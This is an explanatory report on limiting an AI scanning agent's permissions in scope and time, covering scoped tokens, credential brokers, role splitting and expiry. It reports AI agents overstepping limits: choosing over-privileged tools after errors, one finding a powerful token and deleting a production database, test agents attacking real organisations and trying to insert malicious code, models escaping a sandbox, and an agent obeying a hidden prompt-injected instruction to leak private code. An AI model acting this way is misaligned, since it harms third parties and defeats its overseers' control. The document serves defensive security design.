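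### Agents that choose more powerful tools than they need

PocketOS's agent turned to a powerful token after hitting an obstacle. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this regularly. They gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools that could all complete the task. Three of the tools had ordinary permissions and three had much broader ones. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which checks and records the change, or write directly to the employee database and skip the checks.

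The ordinary tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection. The agent then had up to five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. Yang and colleagues counted a violation whenever an agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

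Errors caused most of the violations. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated failures make a model less confident in ordinary tools. A scanning agent will run into many such errors, because builds fail, test servers time out and code hosts limit how many requests a program can make.

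Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its unnecessary use of powerful tools. A version of Qwen2.5 trained this way refused 85.8% of harmful requests, up from 21.6%, but its rate of unnecessary powerful-tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because a request such as changing an employee's manager is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse it. The danger comes from how the model carries out the task.

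In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (October 2026) reran all 544 tasks on eight models to test two simple remedies. One was an instruction to use the fewest permissions possible and to retry at the same level after an error. The other was a label on each tool giving its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The table gives results, as percentages of tasks, for the seven models in both studies. "Premature use" means using a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

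| Model | Premature use, Yang and colleagues | Premature use, rerun | Premature use, rerun with both remedies | Completed with ordinary tools only, rerun | Completed with ordinary tools only, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 56.6 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 12.9 | 2.0 | 69.1 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3 | 38.4 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
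| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

The remedies were less effective than the premature-use columns suggest. With labels alone, many agents tried all three ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one. This no longer counted as premature, but it was still unnecessary, because every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. The instruction to retry did more to prevent this, but five of the eight models never completed more than a third of the tasks with ordinary tools alone, whichever remedies they had.

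Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored low for a different reason. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, received three errors, then stopped and reported the problem, often explaining that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. For the payments scan, it is much better for an agent to leave the test unfinished and report the problem clearly than to find its own way around an error. An agent that gave up every time a server was briefly busy would still be annoying.

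These rates don't predict how often a real scanning agent will overreach. The tools were simulated, and the researchers designed every task so that an ordinary tool would be enough. An agent in a real system often can't know whether that is true. The results also depend on the setup, as the gap between the two figures for Llama-3.1-8B shows, and neither study tested the newest models. But across several model families, errors made agents more likely to turn to more powerful tools, which resembles what happened at PocketOS.

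Parkinson and colleagues regard labels as an easy addition to enforcement that can't replace it. The hypothetical company can also leave powerful tools out of the harness. If the agent has one tool for searching the payments code and another for searching all 400 repositories, it may switch to the broader one when the first times out. If only the payments search is available, the harness can retry the request automatically or record the failure for an engineer.

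### Security tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, AI agents in two sets of security tests took action against real organisations. Testers had asked the models in both cases to carry out cyberattacks, which makes these cases more extreme than ordinary scanning. Anthropic's testers did not intend their agents to have internet access, while Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed it.

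In a review of past tests, Anthropic found that Claude models had reached the internet during tests involving another company's environment and had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, six of the 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access were affected, or about one in 23,500.

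Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that the tests were supposed to take place in isolated, fictional environments. After the misconfiguration, the agents were at first arguably doing what the testers had asked, but to the wrong targets. Paganini reports that the three models involved (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype) behaved differently from one another once evidence emerged that the targets were real. An agent that continues an attack despite such evidence has exceeded its task, even if its instructions never mentioned real companies.

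From 25 to 28 July, Britain's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge for agents 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs (about 8%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the agents had internet access during the tests and that the institute had switched off the filters that normally block misuse of the models for hacking. The most serious action was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), says the attempts failed and caused no known harm. Because the institute meant the agents to have internet access,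 this is a fairly clear case of agents using intended access to exceed their task.

Neither rate applies directly to the payments scan. The company asks its agent to find and report flaws in the company's code, which gives the agent much less reason to attack anyone else. A commercial scanning product would also normally keep its misuse filters on. A company that used a model with filters relaxed for security work and let it develop attacks with an open internet connection would be much closer to the British test conditions. Lowenstein Sandler cautions that Anthropic's disclosure and an earlier one by OpenAI do not establish a pattern across the industry.

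The configuration error is more relevant to ordinary scanning. A company that lets an agent test attacks in a sandbox also assumes that the sandbox is closed, and Anthropic discovered its mistake only when it reviewed its records. Before each scan, the invented company could run a small, ordinary program inside the sandbox to try to contact an outside website, the production account and the payroll repositories. If any attempt succeeded, the harness would cancel the scan. This test would detect a connection that someone had left open by accident, but not one that an agent had to force open, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of an isolated test environment earlier that month.

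## Grants limited to one purpose

A code host can't enforce even a purpose as clear as "scan the payments service for vulnerabilities". It can only check who is making a request, what they want to do and in which repository. A company therefore has to translate each purpose into rules about identities, actions and resources. These rules never match the purpose exactly, because an agent needs the same permission to read code whether it is looking for flaws to report or to exploit.

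In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources on how to apply such rules to agents. They argue that a system should check the rules every time an agent uses a tool, since a valid credential doesn't show that anyone authorised the particular action. Each check must establish whose authority the agent is using, for which task and within what limits.

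### An identity and an owner for each agent

The code host can apply a rule about the scanning agent only if it can distinguish the agent from Ana and from other programs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for agents on Kubernetes, therefore gives a separate service account to every agent and to every class of server that provides tools. Agents also use cloud identities instead of fixed keys, so the cloud provider's records show which agent took each action.

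Each identity also needs a person responsible for it. *AI Identity* (2026) summarises advice from the Non-Human Identity Management Group that companies keep a register naming an owner for every identity they issue. If the invented company names Ana as the scanning agent's owner, she approves changes to its access and decides when the company no longer needs it. When she moves to another team, someone else has to take over, or the agent will keep scanning with nobody responsible for it.

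A service account usually identifies a program, and the invented company might use the same program to scan its payments code on Monday and its payroll code on Tuesday. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) considers traditional service accounts insufficient for agents, and notes that Microsoft, Okta and other vendors have been developing identity products for them. OpenAI recommends combining several facts into an agent's identity, including its software components, the running copy and the task. The company could then give Monday's scan access to the payments code and Tuesday's scan access to the payroll code, even though the same program runs both.

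Claude Tag, an Anthropic product in public beta, gives one agent different access in different chat channels. Anthropic's *Configure GitHub access* explains that the agent has its own GitHub identity, so its pull requests appear under Claude's name, not the requester's. Administrators put repositories in an "access bundle" and attach the bundle to channels. If the payments repositories are only in one bundle, nobody can use the agent to reach them from a channel with a different bundle. Administrators can also choose to connect every repository, but that would remove most of the benefit.

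### Four roles for one scan

The company can divide the weekly scan among four roles. A reader searches the payments code, a tester tries out suspected flaws, a ticket writer reports the confirmed ones, and a fix proposer drafts changes. The harness runs a separate agent for each role and gives each agent its own grant. An instruction hidden in a library might still mislead the reader, but the reader has no permission to create a ticket or change code.

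*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving an agent only the tools it needs for its current step. For example, an agent that has to calculate a total cost and then email it should have a calculator but no email access during the calculation, so that an attacker cannot get it to send a message at that point. The paper also recommends that a planning model write the whole plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, so that this text cannot add steps.

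A vulnerability scan does not fit such a plan well, because the agent cannot know which files to open until it has read others. But the company can set the order of the roles in the harness's ordinary code. The reader's work would then always go to the tester, never straight to the fix proposer, whatever the reader writes.

The roles still have to pass findings to one another, and a finding can carry a hidden instruction. As a precaution, Del Rosario and colleagues describe having the model that handles untrusted text return its results in a strict, data-only format. The reader could give the file and line number and choose the type of flaw from a fixed list. But the tester also needs to know how to trigger the flaw, which is hard to express without free text, so an instruction may still get through.

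### From a task to a credential

The harness should hold no permissions for the scan until the scan begins. It can obtain them in six steps:

1. A scheduler creates a record of the task, which lists the roles and resources that Ana approved when she set up the scan. The agents cannot edit this record.
2. The harness proves its identity. The platform that runs it checks which program is running and where, then issues a short-lived certificate.
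3. The harness requests a grant for one role, such as the reader. A policy service compares the request with the task record and refuses anything the record does not list.
4. A credential broker, which is a trusted service outside the model, obtains a credential that covers only the approved actions and resources.
5. When the reader wants to open a file, the harness sends the request to the broker, which adds the credential and forwards it to the code host.
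6. The code host checks whether the credential covers that repository, then returns the file or an error.

OpenAI recommends a similar sequence and advises companies to keep credentials out of the agent's context window, where a manipulated model could reveal them.

Companies can use SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs, for the second step. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, SPIRE, the software that implements it, can give an agent a short-lived identity and renew it automatically, so nobody has to store a password on the machine. *AI Identity* reports that HashiCorp Vault, a store for secrets, has accepted SPIFFE identities directly since version 1.21, so a program no longer needs one secret to collect its others. SPIRE works only where a company knows and controls the machines. If a vendor runs the scanning agent, the example company has to rely on the vendor to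 identify the agent correctly.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for healthcare AI agents in which a broker keeps credentials out of the agents' reach. Its developers had audited their own agents and found credentials scattered across settings files, some of which any user of the machine could read. In the new design, each agent sends its requests to its own separate container, which holds all the credentials. The container adds the right credential, forwards the request and returns the answer. It also limits how often the agent can send requests, where they can go and how large they can be. Under this design, the powerful token that PocketOS's agent found in a file would not have been stored there.

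An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the broker while the agent is running, so hiding a credential doesn't limit the access it grants. If the hidden token covers 400 repositories, a manipulated agent can request files from all of them unless the broker blocks the requests. The broker is also an attractive target because it holds or can create every credential the scan uses. The invented company should keep the broker off the machine where the tester runs attack code.

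### Exchanging a broad token for a narrower one

The broker needs a way to exchange one token for another. OAuth, the standard behind the tokens in the Salesloft Drift thefts, has an extension for this. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines a request that contains a *subject token*, which identifies the party on whose behalf the program requests access. The request can also contain the target service, the permissions requested, and an *actor token*, which identifies the party that will use the access. An authorization server checks the request against its policy and returns a new token. In the specification's example, the new token works at one internal service for one minute.

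When an agent acts for a person, the company has to choose between *impersonation* and *delegation*. If the agent impersonates Ana, the code host cannot distinguish its requests from hers. With delegation, the token identifies both Ana and the agent acting for her. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends delegation tokens with fewer permissions than the user has, to prevent the agent from becoming a confused deputy. Neither applies to the weekly scan, because the agent runs on a schedule and acts on its own behalf. Delegation would be useful if Ana started an extra scan by hand.

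Token exchange can also grant more access than the requester intended. Jones and colleagues explain that a request for several permissions at several services is a request for every permission at every service. Suppose the harness needs to read code and create tickets, so it requests one token with "read" and "create" permissions for both the code host and the ticket system. That token could also let it read tickets and create files on the code host. The harness should therefore request a separate token for each service.

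The specification lets each company decide whether a program must authenticate before it exchanges a token. If a company doesn't require this, anyone who steals one token can trade it for others. The exchange also leaves the old token valid and does not closely link it to the new one, so the new token may keep working until it expires, even if someone cancels the old one.

A second extension, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023; RFC 9396), makes requests more precise by adding a field for detailed authorization data. An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label for a kind of action. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a bank transfer. A scope can allow an agent to transfer money, but it cannot limit the agent to transferring $100 to Bob. The new field can hold the amount and the recipient.

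*Beyond OAuth* argues that the newer standard has no way to represent a task, so each call still needs its own authorization and users must confirm every step. That would be impractical for the reader, which might open thousands of files in four hours, but a list of repositories is detailed enough for it. The fix proposer might open only a few pull requests a week, so the company could authorize each one separately, with the repository and branch in the request. Both extensions help only if the service that receives the token can interpret and enforce the details.

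### Tokens for repositories and cloud accounts

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, by Parkinson and colleagues, compares the narrow tokens that a GitHub App can issue with a "classic" personal token that has full repository scope. An agent that connects through GitHub's MCP server with a classic token can use about 40 tools in every repository its user can access, and 16 of those tools can write. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools. A GitHub App's tokens can be limited to named repositories and permissions, and they expire after an hour.

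For the payments scan, the broker would hold the app's private key and request a token to read the 3 payments repositories. The company should also install the app only on repositories that a scan might need. As the CodeRabbit case showed, anyone who steals the private key can create tokens for every repository where the app is installed, however narrow the earlier tokens were.

In a cloud account, the company instead creates a role with a fixed set of permissions, and a program temporarily assumes that role. When it does, it can attach a *session policy*, which can remove permissions for that session but cannot add any. AWS recommends setting broad limits in the role and task-specific limits in the session policy. For example, the tester's role might cover the whole staging account, while its session policy allows only the payments service there.

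AWS also lets customers attach conditions to permissions, such as requiring requests to come from the company's private network. That condition would make a stolen credential useless on the thief's own computer, but it would not help against an attacker who controls the harness, because that attacker's requests come from inside the network.

### Four grants for the payments scan

The table turns the minimum access for each step of the scan into four grants for the invented company.

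| Role | Resources | Allowed actions | Refused actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | The 3 payments repositories; named repositories that share code with them; an exported copy of the payments service's settings | Read | Change code or settings; open other repositories; read tickets; contact the internet |
| Tester | A sandbox; the payments service in staging; two test customers | Run code in the sandbox; send requests to the service as a test customer | Use administrator rights; contact the internet; use the production account |
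| Ticket writer | The payments ticket project | Create tickets; read the short list of possible duplicates | Edit, close or delete tickets; open other projects; read code repositories |
| Fix proposer | The one repository with the confirmed flaw | Read code; create a branch; open a pull request | Change the main branch; merge; edit workflow files or repository settings |

The harness copies the code that the tester needs into the sandbox, so the tester does not need a credential for the code host.

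The token alone cannot enforce every refusal. A review rule on the code host has to keep the fix proposer from changing the main branch. The internet restrictions have to come from the network around the sandbox and the harness. If the company only writes these restrictions into the agents' instructions, nothing enforces those entries in the table.

### Having software choose the permissions

The company can write these four grants by hand because the scan is the same every week. For tasks that vary, software could choose the permissions, as it did in Noyan's experiment of September 2026. The experiment's fictional company had six departments and 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Each permission had a risk weight of 1, 2 or 3, and the weights totaled 31.

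The system granted a permission only if the department's role allowed it, a small language model predicted that the task needed it, and no rule forbade combining it with another permission. Noyan trained the model on 500 written tasks and tested the system on the other 100. The table compares the results with granting all 15 permissions for every task.

| Checks in use | Permissions removed, weighted by risk | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
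|---|---|---|
| Department limits | 27.9% | 2% |
| Small model | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |
| Both, plus forbidden combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

The middle column makes the system look better than it is, because it counts every permission removed, including those that tasks needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Adding department limits to the small model gained only 0.2 points, and it did so by removing permissions that two tasks needed. All the tasks were honest, though, and the limits may still be worth having against an attacker, who could mislead the small model by rewriting a task description but couldn't change what the department's role allows.

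At the settings Noyan used for the main comparison, a larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld a needed permission from 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small model. But it gave unnecessary permissions to 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model. No setting of either model met Noyan's standard for real use, which also required high precision. The training and test tasks came from the same six departments, so the small model may simply have memorised what each department usually does.

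The rules against combinations had no effect when the small model was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then tested the rules without the model. They cut the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. In the security department, they blocked 20 of 90 tasks. Nineteen of these needed web access but not the database, and the rule removed web access anyway because the department was allowed to use both. A rule based on the permissions each task used would avoid most of these errors, though Noyan has not tested one.

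This supports dividing the weekly scan into roles. A rule against combining private code with outside access might block legitimate work if the company applied it to the whole scan. The company can apply the rule to each of the four grants separately without blocking anything that grant's role needs.

Other researchers use a model to propose permissions and an ordinary program to check them. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) describe a system in which a model drafts short-lived permissions from the user's request, documents and tool results, and a fixed program checks them before any action takes effect. They argue that a document should not be able to widen access as the user can, because its text and the user's request deserve different levels of trust. *Beyond OAuth* uses a model only once, to translate a written description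 into rules, and uses ordinary code for every later check.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) avoids the problem by having people write the permitted actions and resources for each task. Its experiment compares a broad token with three narrower arrangements. The first is a token that lists the permitted actions and resources. The second also ties the token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. In the third, a separate policy program decides whether to allow each request, and the system refuses the request if the program fails to give a valid answer. The key-bound tokens passed all 8 of the researchers' tests, including attempts to use a stolen token and a copied request. The policy program passed all 21 of its tests, allowing the 4 requests it should allow and refusing the 17 it should refuse.

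These tests are good evidence that the mechanisms block the requests they should block. The researchers chose the cases in advance, so a different attack might still succeed. Even so, enforcing permissions looks much easier than working out from a task description what they should be.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose *elastic least privilege*, in which an agent starts with very little access and requests more as it works. The agent always holds a *baseline* of permissions and can add others from a wider *envelope* that its owner approves in advance. A *ceiling* forbids dangerous combinations, even if the agent requests them or its owner would allow them at the time.

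Each extra permission uses up a budget for as long as the agent holds it. In the proposal's example, permission to read has a weight of 1, permission to write 3 and administrative control 9. The system multiplies these weights by a factor that rises as the agent gets closer to the ceiling:

multiplier = 1 / (1 − *p*)

Here, *p* is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent already has. The example's ceiling forbids an agent from combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change something or send data out. The multiplier is 1.5 if the agent has one of the three and 3 if it has two. The system refuses a request that would complete the combination. Repeated requests also raise the price.

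An agent that reads public issues and has to fix a failing build in a public repository could start with read access at 1.5 units a minute, or take both read and write access immediately at 12 units a minute. In the researchers' simulation, an agent that reads first and then briefly takes write access uses 93 units. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 240. The new part of the proposal is that the agent can see these charges before it chooses.

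The same simulation includes an agent that follows a hidden instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out, but the ceiling stops it from opening a public pull request, even after it gives up access to the private code, because the system remembers what the agent has read. The researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, and nobody has yet shown that real agents would respond sensibly to the prices.

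In the payments scan, the reader handles private code and text from outsiders, so it already has two of the three properties. The ceiling therefore prevents it from filing tickets, which would add the third. A separate ticket writer would also exceed the ceiling if it received the same untrusted text along with the sensitive finding. Parkinson and colleagues would require either an owner's approval for that use or a trusted program that cleans the finding before passing it on. The format in which the roles exchange findings is therefore as important as their permissions.

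### How Cynative blocks writes

Cynative, the open-source security agent, uses a simpler rule. It refuses every action that could change something unless the operator has allowed changes. According to Help Net Security, the tool applies this rule to code hosts, cloud accounts and clusters. Before it attaches a credential to a request, it classifies the action and checks whether a standard read-only policy would permit it.

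Cloud providers often add new actions, so a fixed list would soon be out of date. For AWS, Cynative downloads the provider's descriptions of its actions and keeps them for 24 hours by default. It refuses any action it cannot match to the read-only policy. Co-founder Shaked Zin says the worst outcome is a short delay before the tool permits a new harmless action, "never a write let through".

That is the maker's claim, and neither Zin nor Help Net Security cites an independent test of it. The claim holds only if Cynative classifies every action correctly and the agent cannot send a request that skips the check. Someone could test both conditions by trying every known write action against the tool and by trying to bypass it from inside its sandbox.

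Cynative's design is strongest when the cloud provider also enforces the read-only limit. If the operator uses a temporary AWS role, the tool exchanges the role's credentials for read-only ones, so AWS would refuse a write even if Cynative's own check failed. Help Net Security describes this second check only for AWS roles. Elsewhere, the tool uses whatever credentials are already available in the operator's command line, which may permit much more than reading. At the invented company, Ana should not run it with an administrator's credentials and rely on Cynative's own check to block writes.

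A read-only agent also cannot confirm every flaw it suspects. In Cynative's demonstration, the agent can read both of the faulty settings that could let an outsider take over a cloud account, so it verifies that flaw. To prove the flaw in the refund page, someone has to request a refund on another customer's order, which changes data. Cynative marks such findings as unverified and low-confidence. The company would still need the tester, with permission to make changes in staging.

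### When permissions are broader than the purpose

A platform may not offer a permission as narrow as the task. GitHub's permission to read contents applies to a whole repository, so the company cannot use it to give the reader the refund code without also exposing a file of test passwords beside it. In Noyan's experiment, one permission covered reading any database, whether it held public information or personal records, and accounted for 34% of the excess risk that remained after the small model had made its choices. Noyan concludes that splitting such permissions would help more than improving the model.

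Claude Tag has a similar difficulty with automated jobs on GitHub. Anthropic sets the agent's permissions for these jobs, and customers cannot change them. The agent cannot start a job directly, because that would run new code with access to the repository's secrets. But it can push a branch, which starts any job that the repository runs on a push. These jobs can often use the repository's secrets too, and may run build or test scripts that the agent has just changed. The invented company's fix proposer would have the same ability. The company should keep secrets out of jobs that run on unreviewed branches, or have a person apply the patch.

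The company can also put a small program between an agent and a platform. If the ticket system uses one permission for both creating and editing tickets, the program can hold that permission and offer the ticket writer only a "create" function. But someone has to maintain the program, and a flaw in it could expose the wider permission.

### What read-only access can expose

Cloud providers offer ready-made read-only roles, but these may give access to build logs, stored files or settings that contain passwords for other systems. OpenAI notes that reading sensitive data may not change a system, but that a company cannot always undo a disclosure.

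Elastic least privilege does not fully solve this, because its scale gives reading the lowest weight. Parkinson and colleagues account for secrecy separately by labelling some data as sensitive, which works only if the labels are right. If nobody has labelled a log that contains a database password, reading it still gets the lowest weight, and the password does not count toward the ceiling.

The hypothetical company should remove passwords from the code and the exported settings. It should also explicitly deny the scan's cloud roles access to stored secrets and customer files, because a role labelled "read-only" may still allow the scan to read them.

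### When a scan needs other repositories

Narrow grants cause the most trouble when the agent has to follow a flaw into code outside the grant. If it cannot open a shared login library, for example, it may dismiss a real flaw or report a false one. Adding the library during the scan can also be hard. In Claude Tag, a new repository grant applies only to new conversations, so the agent would have to start again.

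OpenAI recommends that an agent pause when a legitimate task exceeds its scope and ask for a decision rather than widen its own access. This works if requests are rare, but people stop reading them when they are frequent. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Some of those requests were surely reasonable, but a person who approves nearly everything may not notice an unreasonable one.

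The company can avoid sending Ana most of these requests by having her review and approve, in advance, a list of repositories that share code with the payments service. When the reader requests a repository on the list, the policy service can grant access automatically after checking that the code is connected. A request for the payroll repository would fail this check, even if a hidden instruction had given the agent a convincing reason. Ana would decide only on requests outside the list.

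Even with only a few repositories in each automatically approved scan, a year of scans could give the agent much of the company's code if the company never discards what earlier scans read. Surapani and colleagues list limiting this kind of aggregation among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. The company can reduce the risk by starting each scan with an empty context and deleting the copied code afterwards, so that a manipulated agent can reveal only what it read in that scan.

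## Grants limited in time

The reader's grant covers only a few repositories, but if it stays in place all week, it still counts as standing access. Expiry times can prevent this, but access can have several, and a short one on the token does little if the others are long or missing.

### Identity, permission, token and approval

The agent's *identity* is its account, which may last for years. Microsoft suggests keeping it stable and putting time limits on permissions, tokens or approvals. If each weekly scan used a new identity, Ana would have to look under 52 names to find out what the agent did in a year.

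The *permission* is the rule that lets the agent's identity read the three payments repositories, and the company wants it to apply for four hours a week. The *token* is the credential the agent sends with its requests, and it may stop working before the permission ends. An *approval* is a person's consent to a particular action. If Ana agrees at 10:00 to let the agent read a production setting, the company has to decide whether her approval still counts at 10:20, or after someone has changed the setting.

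The token's lifetime is the easiest of these to look up, but the agent's access can last longer than the token. A GitHub App's installation token expires after one hour, and GitHub offers developers a software library that generates a new token when the old one expires. The app needs its private key to do this, and GitHub notes that private keys do not expire. If the harness holds the key and nothing else limits the access, the agent has standing access to the repositories and can read them at any time.

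Short tokens are still worthwhile. If one leaks into a log, a thief has at most an hour to use it.

To make the permission temporary, the company has to control renewal. If a credential broker holds the private key, it can issue tokens only during the four-hour scan. But GitHub has no record of that limit, so it would accept a token that someone created with a stolen key at any other time. The organisation's owner could suspend the app between scans, but someone would then have to restore it every week, and a program that did so automatically would need powerful rights of its own.

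AWS can enforce the time window itself, because customers can attach a time condition to a permission. The broker could include each scan's start and end times in the tester's permissions. AWS would then refuse requests outside those times even if the credential was still valid.

### Token lifetimes on GitHub, AWS and Atlassian

GitHub, AWS and Atlassian all issue one-hour tokens, but GitHub and Atlassian also offer credentials that last a year or longer. The table's sources are GitHub's list of credential types, AWS's *AssumeRole* and *maxSessionDuration*, and Atlassian's *Create OAuth 2.0 credential for service accounts* and *Manage API tokens for service accounts*.

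| Platform | Credential | Lifetime | How a program or person gets another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | App installation token | 1 hour | With the app's private key, which does not expire |
| GitHub | App token that acts for a user | 8 hours by default | With a refresh token, which lasts 6 months |
| GitHub | Token for an automated job | Until the job ends | GitHub creates one for the next job |
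| GitHub | Fine-grained personal token | Up to 1 year, or no expiry | The user creates one |
| GitHub | Deploy key, which opens one repository | No expiry | A repository administrator adds one |
| AWS | Temporary credentials for a role | 1 hour by default; 15 minutes to 12 hours | By assuming the role again |
| AWS | The same, when one role assumes another | At most 1 hour | By assuming the role again |
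| Atlassian | OAuth access token for a service account | 60 minutes | With a stored client ID and secret |
| Atlassian | API token for a service account | 1 to 365 days; 1 year by default | An administrator creates one |

AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes for agents. An administrator can set a role's maximum session length anywhere from 1 to 12 hours, so a program can request a much longer session if the role allows it.

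The scanning vendor OX Security connects to Jira with Atlassian's 60-minute tokens. OX Security's *Connecting Jira with a Service Account OAuth 2.0* describes this as safer than using an API token because the long-lived secret isn't sent with every request. This is an improvement, but the product can keep using the secret to get new tokens until someone revokes it. Atlassian's instructions for creating the secret don't mention an expiry date.

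A platform can also set a final date for renewal. When Atlassian introduced rotating refresh tokens, it had them expire after 90 days without use, and after 365 days regardless of use, when the user has to consent again. A weekly scan would never reach the 90-day limit, because each use resets it, so only the yearly limit would make anyone reconsider the access. Administrators can turn off such limits on some services. Atlassian's *Require access token expiry* explains that Bitbucket, the company's code host, sets a maximum of 365 days by default but also offers "No expiry".

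### Hours of access and hours of work

The 52 scans take 208 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 2.4%. An agent with standing access also holds its permissions for the other 8,552 hours, when it does no work.

To combine time with scope, multiply the number of repositories by the hours of access. The table gives the result in repository-hours per year.

| Repositories in the grant | Access all year | Access during scans only |
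|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 3,504,000 | 83,200 |
| The 3 payments repositories | 26,280 | 624 |

The narrowest grant has about 1/5,600 of the exposure of the widest. Cutting the number of repositories reduces exposure by a factor of 133, and cutting the hours by a factor of 42. The real figure would be slightly higher than 624, because the reader also needs some repositories that share code with the payments service.

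### Why the risk falls by less

Measuring exposure in repository-hours assumes that every hour is equally risky, so the danger does not fall by the full factor of 5,600. The assumption is reasonable for a thief who finds a credential at a random moment, for example in an old backup. If the credential works only during scans, such a thief has a 2.4% chance of finding it while it works.

Prompt injection happens only while the agent is reading, so all of it falls within the 208 hours that remain. An attack through a tampered scanner also falls within those hours. The malicious version of Trivy collected secrets when organisations ran it, which is when a just-in-time credential would be present.

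Suppose half the expected harm comes from credential theft spread evenly over the year and half from attacks on the agent while it works. Limiting access to scan hours would remove 97.6% of the first half and none of the second. Total expected harm would fall by about 49%, which is a large reduction for a simple change but far short of a 42-fold reduction.

Four hours is also a long time for a program. PocketOS's agent deleted a production database with one request in nine seconds, and a four-hour scan lasts 1,600 times as long. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that problems can be harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions. An expiry time limits how long an attack can continue, but it won't stop one that takes only a few seconds.

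Expiry does more against slow attacks than against fast ones. The attackers who stole Drift's tokens used them over ten days. If the tokens had expired after an hour, the attackers would have had to keep obtaining new ones. They might have managed it, since they had already broken into Drift's cloud environment, but each attempt would have given someone another chance to notice them.

### Renewal during a long scan

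If the broker replaces each one-hour token five minutes before it expires, a four-hour scan needs five tokens, and the last one remains valid for 40 minutes after the scan ends. Over 52 scans, this would add about 35 hours of access to the planned 208. GitHub lets an app cancel its own installation token early, so the broker can cancel the last token when the scan finishes.

Before renewing a token, the broker should check that the scan is still running, that its four hours have not ended and that Ana has not withdrawn the grant. If the broker checked only that the previous token was valid, a harness that had crashed or got stuck could keep renewing access for a scan that stopped hours ago. The new token should also cover no more than the old one. If the broker requests a token without listing repositories, GitHub returns one for every repository where the company has installed the app.

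An administrator could let the tester's AWS session last the full four hours, but stolen credentials would then work for up to four hours too. If the broker runs under an AWS role and uses it to assume the tester's role, AWS limits the session to one hour. Spacelift runs infrastructure jobs for customers, and its *Managing AWS credentials for long-running jobs* explains that, under this limit, jobs that take more than an hour may fail because their credentials expire.

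Spacelift recommends that the worker, the machine running the job, assume the role directly, which allows sessions of up to 12 hours. That may suit a job with fixed code, but it would be a poor choice for the tester because the machine running attack code could then obtain its own cloud credentials. Renewing credentials through the broker takes more engineering but keeps them under the broker's control.

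### When access expires in the middle of a task

If a token expires while the reader is tracing a flaw, the code host returns an error. The harness should handle this error by renewing the token and repeating the request. The agent then has no reason to look for another credential, which is what PocketOS's agent did.

Repeating a request is safe when the agent is only reading, but with a write it may be unclear whether the first attempt worked. The ticket writer could file the same ticket twice, so the harness should first check whether the ticket already exists. Expiry can also leave work half done. The fix proposer might create a branch but lose access before it opens the pull request, or the tester might leave a test order in staging. The harness needs a list of what it has created and enough time at the end to finish or remove it.

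It therefore makes sense to stop taking on new work before the permission ends. The invented company's agents could stop starting new traces after three hours and 45 minutes, then use the last 15 minutes to save progress and clean up. The harness would record unfinished traces for the following week.

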